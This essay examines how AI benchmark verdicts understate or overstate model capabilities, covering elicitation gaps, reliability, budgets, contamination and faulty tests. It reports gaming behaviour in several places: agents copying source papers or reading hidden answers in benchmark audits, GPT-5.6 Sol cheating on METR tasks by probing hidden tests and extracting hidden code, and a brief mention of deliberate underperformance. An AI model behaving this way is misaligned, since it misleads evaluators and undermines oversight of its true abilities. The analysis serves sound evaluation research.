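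A model's average score over natural phrasings can be very different from its score with the most helpful phrasing. Suppose a model solves 45% of a set of tasks on average and 60% in the best case. If the threshold is 50%, the model fails on its average score but passes on its best-case score. The average is a better guide to what a company's ordinary customers will experience. The best case matters more if the company is worried about a determined attacker, who will look for the phrasing that works.

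### Whether there is anything beyond performance

An operationalist, who shares Bridgman's view of concepts, would say that these theories disagree because they describe something that doesn't exist. On this view, a model has a success rate under each protocol and no underlying capability beyond those rates. The view has some appeal because anyone can observe a success rate, and nobody has to decide whether "reasoning" is a real property of a model.

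Much of current practice is operationalist by default. If the designers of a reasoning benchmark never say what they mean by reasoning, the word ends up meaning whatever their questions test. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half relied on a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or on no definition at all.

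Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, thinks this affects what developers build. Once researchers accept a score as evidence of a capability, developers optimise for the score, and the benchmark's version of the capability gradually replaces the original concept. He distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop tracking a fixed target once people optimise for it. He argues that here the target changes as well.

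A more careful operationalist could define a capability as a model's success rates under every possible protocol, including those that nobody has run. A verdict about a capability could then be false, because it could be wrong about an untested protocol. But this definition loses much of operationalism's original appeal, since nobody will ever observe most of those success rates.

The opposing position is that a capability is real but relative to the conditions. A model can do X with elicitation e, budget b and required reliability r if

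P(success at X | e, b) ≥ r

Once an evaluator has specified the tasks, e, b and r, the model either meets the condition or doesn't, whether or not anyone runs the test. A verdict on whether it does can therefore be wrong.

This position matches the careful version of operationalism on the table, but the two may differ on why its entries are related. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends "methodological realism", which starts from the hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes. Researchers build measurement models on that hypothesis and treat consistent, predictive results as evidence that the attributes exist. If an evaluator can use a model's results in one harness to predict its results in others, a common cause is a good explanation. Jo and Wilson's experiment is evidence against such attributes, at least for small models, because a stable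 ability should not depend so much on wording.

The answer may differ between capabilities, and a realist has more to prove about the broader ones. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), inferring a hidden attribute from scores requires a plausible theory of what the attribute is and how it relates to other attributes. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) points out that psychologists needed many studies over several years to establish that working memory exists. An evaluator who claims only that a model solves a specified kind of task under specified conditions doesn't need such a theory.

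Kalaitzidis considers a benchmark inadequate if a system can pass it without the mechanism that the capability requires. But Harding and Sharadin would accept that the vase expert can detect forgeries if a simple rule gave him the right answer for every vase. On the relative account, the mechanism is evidence of how a system will perform in untested conditions, not part of what the claim means. For example, a rule based on the wear on a vase will fail as soon as a forger learns to imitate wear.

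### How reliable is reliable enough

The required reliability r can change whether a model counts as able to do a task, even when the tasks, the harness and the budget stay the same. The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes at a success rate of 50%, and 27 minutes at 80%.

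METR fits the same form of curve as item response theory, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty, so the 50% horizon is the model's ability expressed in hours. The published 50% and 80% horizons imply that each doubling of task length cut Claude Opus 4.5's odds of success by about a third. On that curve it would complete about 63% of two-hour tasks, so whether it could do two-hour tasks depends on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%. The 90% horizon would be about seven minutes.

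The horizon also depends on which tasks are used. METR (2026) later expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and found that its estimates changed, mainly because of the new tasks and random noise.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length might solve each task on half of its attempts, or it might always solve half of the tasks and always fail the rest. Retrying a failed task helps only in the first case.

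Repeated attempts at a single task show how an evaluation result differs from true capability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network in 3 of 10 attempts at the UK's AI Security Institute. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model therefore almost certainly can't do the task under those conditions if "can" means succeeding at least 80% of the time, but it probably can if 10% is enough.

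Long tasks make small differences in reliability matter more. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of them, and to finish 80%, it would need about 99.3% per step. Real attacks aren't this regular, but the calculation shows how a model could be very good at every step and still usually fail to finish the task.

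How much reliability to require depends on the consequences of failure and who bears them. A company that wants a model to run its payroll needs it to succeed nearly every time. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single set of circumstances may be cause for concern. An attacker who can retry freely may be satisfied with 3 successes in 10 attempts, but not if the first failure alerts the network's defenders.

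### One success in a thousand, a hint and fine-tuning

Suppose a model produces a correct page-long proof of a theorem once in 1,000 attempts. The conditional analysis implies that the model can't prove the theorem, because it doesn't succeed reliably. An operationalist would report a fail under a protocol that allows one attempt and a pass under one that allows 1,000 and counts any success, and would treat the two results as unrelated. The relative account gives a more useful answer, that the model can prove the theorem with 0.1% reliability, if that is its true success rate. One success in 1,000 attempts is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

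Even a success rate of 0.1% may be evidence of skill, depending on how often guessing would succeed. Random guesses at a three-digit code are right once in 1,000 attempts on average, so a model that does no better has shown no skill. But choosing words at random would practically never produce a correct page-long proof, so a model that occasionally writes one has some relevant ability. These rare successes become useful if a proof-checking program can pick them out. If the true rate is 0.1% and attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, so the model and the checker together can do something that the model can't reliably do alone.

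When a model succeeds only with a hint, it is unclear how much of the task it did itself. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, compares success on a task under three conditions: the evaluator gives the model no help, correct results for the steps that the task depends on, or wrong results for those steps. Suppose a model has to read a company's profits from a chart and say in which year they fell most. If it fails without help but succeeds when given the correct figures, it can compare profits but had trouble reading the chart.

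The hinted success may show that a user could answer the original question with the model's help, if that user would know enough to give the hint, but it doesn't show that the model can answer alone. Success shows neither if the hint contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin's test excludes such success, because a model that repeats the prompt isn't attempting the task. An evaluator can check for this by giving a false hint and seeing whether the model repeats it.

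*Fine-tuning*, further training on a small set of examples, is harder to classify because it changes the model. Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a new model, so its success isn't strictly a success of the old one. They still accept it as indirect evidence about the old model if the extra training needed very little computation compared with the original training. An ability that appears with so little extra training was probably there already. They suggest using the amount of computation needed as a measure of how hard a capability is to elicit.

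The content of the training examples helps show whether training taught a model something new or brought out an ability it already had. The amount of computation isn't enough alone, because even a short course of training can teach something new. Suppose an evaluator trains a model to stop refusing requests, using only examples about cooking, and it then writes working attack software. Those examples can't have taught it how to do that, but examples of attack software might have.

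For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, lets anyone fine-tune it. The company needs to know what people could make the model do for a given amount of money, so its target claim should include fine-tuning in the elicitation and budget. A company that keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning can leave fine-tuning out, as long as nobody steals the weights.

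## Fail verdicts that understate a model

A *false fail* is a fail verdict on a model that can do what the target claim denies. Many false fails come from the *elicitation gap*, the difference between a model's performance in a given test and its performance under the best elicitation within a stated budget:

gap = S* − S

Here S is the score in the test and S* is the highest score that any combination of prompt, tools and harness could produce for that budget. Nobody can try every combination, so an evaluator can only find a minimum for the gap between S and S*. In the invented 20-task test, the model scored 40% in the plain harness and 65% in the better one, so the gap in the plain harness is at least 25 points if luck played no part. The gap changes the verdict because the 50% threshold lies between the two scores. With a threshold of 30%, the model would have passed in both harnesses.

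### Weak prompts and missing tools

A prompt can lower a score by leaving out what the scoring rule rewards. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a model that wastes moves loses points even if it finishes the game. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how the benchmark scores them. Leaving this out suits a benchmark meant to test how well a model works out a game without instructions, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of how few moves the model would need if asked to use as few as possible.

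A prompt can also require more than the scoring rule does. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested models on puzzles, including one about restacking blocks, and accepted any valid solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the prompt required the shortest solution. A computer can find a nearly shortest solution in time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the very shortest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the puzzle grows. A model that followed the instruction may have worked on a harder problem than the one the evaluators scored. The prompt in Apple's revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

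Missing tools can have a larger effect. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which two fairly small models first solved a step of a reasoning task by writing and running a program. The researchers left the program and its output in the record and told the models they could run nothing further. The larger model then got 0.4% of answers right and the smaller one 0.2%, and letting them reflect and revise improved neither score. When the models could run code on a harder version of the task, the larger one often succeeded with a single run, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and correcting its program. An evaluator who withheld the tool would have recorded almost complete failure, although both models could do the task with it.

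### Poor context management

OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task and to continue from a summary when the record grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, work the same way. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the reasoning after every move, therefore tested GPT-5.6 Sol under conditions unlike those it was trained for. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI changed these two settings, the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

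ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September 2026, also show the effect of memory. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings that control how much it reasons before acting (costs are to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
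|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's score depended heavily on the reasoning setting in the Standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% in the Adapter. As TNW points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness at its highest reasoning setting. The Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Adapter and took just over a quarter of the time.

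An evaluator who saw only the Standard results might have concluded that Astra was much less efficient at these games than people are. In the Adapter, at the highest setting, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed that level.

ARC Prize still treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between companies' models, because they all work through the same minimal interface. That interface supplies all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model decide what to write down. A difference between two companies' adapter scores may come partly from their memory features. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

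The Standard result supports the claim that Astra is much better at these games than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the Standard harness. The Adapter result shows that Astra can do better than 62.7%. It is evidence of what people can get from Astra with OpenAI's memory features, but it doesn't show how far Astra is ahead of a model with only a Standard score. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even 99.9% is limited evidence about open-ended work, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

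### Too small a budget

A model may be close to a solution when its budget runs out. This happened on FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set a budget of $300 and 72 hours for a single attempt at each conjecture. The model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

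In the same run, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, but its score doesn't include this result. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts recorded as reaching the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs at the true prices and counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less. The disproof of problem 1 had cost $405, so they recorded a fail. That verdict is correct under the protocol's $300 limit, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Astra couldn't solve the problem.

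The recalculation couldn't correct for everything. When Astra had really spent $300, its tool for checking the remaining budget showed about $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if the tool had shown the true figure.

Epoch made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch keeps 3% as the official score because the extra attempts had different budgets and some conjectures got more attempts than others.

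The cost of a solution varied widely even for one problem. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs from $47 to $271. If the limit had been $200, two of the six would have been scored as fails.

Most of the fails remained fails, however. Epoch completed two to five attempts on each of 56 conjectures, 172 in total, and none succeeded. More tools might not have helped either. Astra already had a computer algebra system, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. On an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, neither the library nor the more elaborate harness had improved accuracy.

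According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The 17 include 12 that Astra never solved for Epoch. Those 12 were therefore solvable, but this doesn't show that the version of Astra Epoch tested could have solved them.

### Too few attempts

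If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, it fails all of k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a test that allows one attempt will record a fail 98% of the time. The chance of at least one success reaches about 50% after 35 attempts and about 87% after 100 (1 − 0.98^100). Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes another set of unsolved problems, on which each model gets four runs per problem. A model with a 2% success rate would have only about an 8% chance of solving a given problem at least once in those four runs.

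Real attempts aren't independent, because the same model reads the same prompt each time. If it misunderstands the task or lacks a necessary fact on one attempt, it will probably do so on the next. The dependence is strongest at a *temperature* of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one, so 100 attempts provide little more information than one. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 failed an eight-disk puzzle at temperature zero but solved it 18.2% of the time with ordinary sampling. Five independent attempts at that rate would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

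The formula also predicts too many solved tasks whenever p varies between tasks and an evaluator uses the average. Suppose a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts over a set of 100 tasks. If its chance is 2% on every task, it will solve about 87 of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, it will solve only two with the same number of attempts.

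Epoch's attempts with Astra show the same effect. On the 61 conjectures with more than one completed attempt, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every conjecture had been equally hard, Astra would have solved about 13 of them at that rate. It solved five, because ten of its 14 successes were on the same two problems. The comparison is rough, since the attempts had different budgets.

A success among many attempts is useful only if someone can recognise it. If a model is right 2% of the time, 100 attempts produce on average two correct answers and 98 wrong ones, and a user who picks one at random has a 2% chance of being right. In mathematics, Lean can identify the correct proofs, and Epoch expects it to accept a wrong one only very rarely. A weaker checker that accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones will pass about two correct answers and five wrong ones, so fewer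 than a third of the accepted answers will be right. A test that counts any success in 100 attempts therefore shows what the model can do with a good checker, and a user without one can't expect the same result.

### Answer keys that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks taken from real projects. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and its repair must pass tests that it can't see. These tests came with the repair that the project's own programmers made, so some of them check for details of that repair.

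OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One task asks for type information to appear in diagrams, and its tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a repair without a function of that name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI's models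 often repaired the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

For its audit, OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the apparent slowdown. The 83.6% ceiling isn't exact, because models pass some faulty tasks, sometimes with the help of details they saw in training.

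A developer has an interest in blaming a benchmark for its models' failures, but OpenAI had helped to create the one it was criticising. In 2024 it had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks to remove these faults, but many remained.

A required answer format can also turn correct work into a fail. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model might find a correct argument but run out of money before translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model's proof resolving Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had written in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability for this reason.

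A fail verdict may also be false because the model deliberately performed worse than it could, even if the evaluator chose the prompt, tools, budget and scoring well.

### A disputed failure: *The Illusion of Thinking*

It can be hard to tell whether a fail is false. In June 2025, Apple published puzzle experiments that set off a long argument about this. Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out long private reasoning before answering, on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

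The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a single wrong move made an answer count as wrong. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which was around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had most of their 64,000 tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the solution algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

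Lawsen, who wrote his reply largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests, partly because of the length of the answers they required. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, and writing down a move takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, and 13 need about 82,000, which doesn't. Eight disks need only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain failures there. In his first version, Lawsen assumed the models needed far more tokens. In the corrected version, he concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. He cites an answer in which a model wrote that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long.

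Stopping early may explain some of the failures, but many answers contained wrong moves. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, and the first wrong move typically came after about 100.

A small, steady error rate could produce much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right about 99.7% of the time, which gives it a 50% chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks. If its errors are independent, its chance is 71% with seven disks, 25% with nine and 6% with ten. Such a model could use the correct method and still fail most large puzzles. Apple's results don't fully fit this explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

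Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he admits he ran too few trials to give firm figures. The program is a standard exercise for students, so the models may have memorized it.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple's tests included such cases. A model's failure on them is no evidence of inability. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles explain only part of the result.

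Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked the model for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards and often moved disks back and forth without finishing.

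Letting a model make one move at a time and see the new position didn't help either. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave a model a tool for this in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, and its performance collapsed just as early.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness that did overcome the problem. It assigns each move to a separate model call, collects answers until one leads by a set number of votes, and discards responses that show signs of error. The system completed a Tower of Hanoi task of over a million moves, about as many as 20 disks require, without a mistake. The model and harness achieved this together, so the result doesn't contradict Apple's finding that a model working through the whole puzzle alone makes errors.

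Apple's fail verdicts were therefore correct if taken to mean that these models couldn't reliably write out hundreds of correct moves in one answer, but false if taken to mean that language models can't solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles by any means. All the models involved date from 2025 or earlier, as in much of the academic literature, so neither claim is about current models.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools raise scores without improving a model's reasoning, which they wanted to measure. That is a good reason to test models without tools, but it doesn't show that a wrong move is a failure of reasoning. A person who knew the method might also lose her place after 100 moves, and few people would conclude that she couldn't reason.

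## Pass verdicts that overstate a model

A model can also pass a test without having the ability that readers infer from the pass. Some of these *false passes* are due to luck, and an evaluator can make those rarer by adding tasks. More tasks don't help if the answers were in the model's training data, the scoring rule gives credit for poor work, the test environment offers an easier way to a high score, or the tasks cover only part of the work that the target claim is about.

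### Answers seen in training

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. If a benchmark's tasks and answers are online, a model may have seen them in training and may recall an answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the tasks and solves the rest at its usual rate p. Its expected score is

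c + (1 − c)p

which is c(1 − p) more than it would get on new tasks. If a model that usually solves 40% of tasks has memorised 5 of the 20 in the invented test, its expected score rises to 55% and its chance of passing rises from 24% to 78%. A model that usually solves 80% would gain only 5 points from the same five tasks, so contamination also makes models look more alike than they are.

Contamination often can't be detected from run records, because a recalled answer can look just like one the model worked out. Faulty tasks sometimes expose it. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, models passed unfair tests with the help of details from training. A capable model can therefore fail a faulty task that another model passes because it remembers the answer.

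### Scoring that gives too much credit

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, scores answers to health questions against lists of criteria. A long answer has more chances to meet the criteria, even if a patient would find a shorter one more useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores for length, deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers.

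Of the eight models it compares, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9). Its answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 55.6 to 57.0. With a pass threshold of 60, GPT-5.1 would have passed before the adjustment and failed after it.

The adjusted score isn't necessarily more accurate, because a fixed length penalty applies equally to useful text and padding. OpenAI accepts that a longer answer may be better if it contains more useful information. But the size of the change shows how much of GPT-5.1's lead could have come from length.

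### Shortcuts in the test environment

An agent with a command line and web access may also find the answer during the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often agents benefit from such shortcuts and how much their scores rise as a result.

They say that a protocol has *protocol validity* if earning the score still requires the intended capability. This is narrower than validity in measurement theory, which covers everything people infer from a score. A protocol can lack protocol validity and still produce sound verdicts. Suppose a software task comes from a public project, and the agent copies the project's own repair from the internet. The tests pass, and if no rule forbids copying, the evaluator has made no mistake. The pass is evidence that the agent can find a repair, but readers will probably take it to mean the agent can write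 one.

Shao and colleagues describe three steps from a shortcut to a misleading score. The protocol exposes something the agent should have had to work out, the agent uses it, and the scorer credits the result. An auditor needs evidence for each step. In one task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, the agent could have read the expected results from a file and returned them. It wrote a working program instead, so its score was genuine.

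A score can also overstate a model's ability when the agent did nothing to trick the scorer. On WildClawBench, an agent had to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading it, without writing anything. The benchmark's own check marked the empty submission invalid, but the scorer still gave it full marks, so the pass was false and arguably unsound.

Exposures come in five kinds: published answers, hidden files or settings that the agent can read, patterns in how a program generated the tasks, feedback from the scorer, and faults in the scorer itself. Published answers were the most common, accounting for 303 of the 352 misleading runs (86%) in the audits with complete records.

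The rarer kinds are harder to spot because the submitted work may look competent. Shao and colleagues constructed a case in which a speed test used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed run. A program could store its results during the warm-up and look them up during the timed run. Storing results is a standard programming technique, so a reviewer who read only the code might see nothing wrong.

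### How often shortcuts mattered, and by how much

The audit covered 2,385 runs from 15 agent benchmarks. Misleading scores were most common on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark of scientific research tasks, where 331 of 494 runs (67.0%) had them. Typically, the agent found the paper behind the task and copied its solution instead of deriving one.

Those 494 passes came from 960 runs by two models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, for an overall pass rate of 51%. Counting the misleading passes as fails lowers the rate to 17%, and excluding those runs lowers it to 26%. The agents might have solved some of the tasks without the paper, so their pass rate without the shortcut probably lies somewhere between 17% and 51%.

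AutoLab had almost the same rate, 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%), but that figure counts every task with an available shortcut, whether or not the agent used it. Outside Frontier Science, the audit found a problem in 100 of 1,891 runs, or about 5%. That rate may still be too high for agent benchmarks in general, because Shao and colleagues chose the runs from five of the benchmarks because they looked suspicious. Five other sets of runs had no misleading scores. The problems were concentrated in a few protocols, and a reader can't tell which ones from the scores alone.

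To measure the effect on a score, Shao and colleagues define a gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. An evaluator can find S_intended by closing the shortcut and running the task again, or from comparable runs that didn't use it. Shao and colleagues had a suitable comparison in five cases, two of which came from the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gaps were:

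| Benchmark | Source of the undeserved credit | Gap G |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The scorer accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | The scoring procedure had a loophole | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback on repeated attempts revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| MLS-Bench | The order of the variables gave away which caused which | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The agent could find the source paper | 0.447 |

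Even the smallest gap would raise a model's score from 40% to about 85%, far above a 50% threshold. But these are individual cases, and their average would be a poor guide to benchmarks in general. The EdgeBench developers found theirs while building the benchmark, and Shao and colleagues constructed the MLS-Bench case as a probe.

Frontier Science runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, while the others averaged 0.403. The runs weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so some of the gap may have other causes.

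One flaw in an evaluation can also lower a score while another raises it. If a plain harness lowers a model's score by 25 points and a shortcut raises it by 25, the score will be about right by accident. Closing only the shortcut would then make the score less accurate.

### What a language-model judge can miss

Records of agent runs can be several megabytes long, so Shao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, as the judge. Their system, HackDetect, first picks out suspicious events. The judge then decides whether each event shows an exposure, its use and the resulting credit, and cites the relevant lines. The system checks those citations against the records.

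To test the judge, they labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand. The agent had copied from a source in 38 of them, and the judge caught 29 of these, a *recall* of 0.76. Of the 31 runs it flagged, 29 were correct, a *precision* of 0.94. The judge missed nine cases of copying and wrongly reported two, which suggests that the true share of misleading passes on Frontier Science may be higher than 67%.

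That precision might not carry over to other benchmarks. The judge wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had derived the answer itself, or about 17%. With the same error rates on a benchmark where only 5% of runs used a shortcut, about four in five flags would be wrong. But twelve runs are too few to establish an error rate, and the judge evidently did better elsewhere. It agreed with all 21 human labels on part of MLS-Bench and flagged none of 300 runs on an internal set of software tasks.

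The judge also assesses only what the first filter selects and what the records contain. In the other 3 of the 53 runs, the model had apparently memorised the answer and used no tools. HackDetect flagged none of them, and Shao and colleagues treat such cases as outside its scope. A clean audit of this kind therefore doesn't rule out contamination.

Writing new tasks may not remove a shortcut either, because they can leak their answers in the same way. A stronger agent may also find a shortcut that earlier ones missed. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scorer change.

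### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation meant to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, using METR's standard software tasks and a simple harness. The result changed more than twentyfold depending on how shortcuts were treated.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated in this harness.

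METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and the upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years.

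A smaller example shows how the treatment of cheating can change the verdict. Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 tasks honestly, cheats on 6 and fails the other 6. It scores 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57% if she leaves out the tasks it cheated on and 70% if she counts cheating as success. With a passing threshold of 50%, the model fails in the first case and passes in the other two.

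Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have honestly solved any of the tasks it cheated on, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. The true figure probably lies between the two results, but even the 11.3 hours could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success.

Excluding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that those tasks were no harder for it than other tasks of similar length. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, this assumption is wrong and the result is too high. Excluding these runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

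METR concluded that none of the three figures was "a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol’s capabilities". Based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it nevertheless believed that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore doubted that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI went further in its July system card and placed the model below "High", a lower threshold in the same framework.

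This judgement is weaker than a successful measurement would have been, because a trend gives too low an estimate for a model that has jumped ahead of it, and the benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing. But METR could answer the question about automated research without a precise horizon. It only had to rule out a very large advance, and other benchmarks would probably have shown signs of one.

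METR published together the three figures, its doubts about them and its overall judgement. A reader who saw only the standard method's figure of 11.3 hours could not have known how much it depended on METR's treatment of cheating.

The conditions on METR's access also affect how far readers can rely on its report. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

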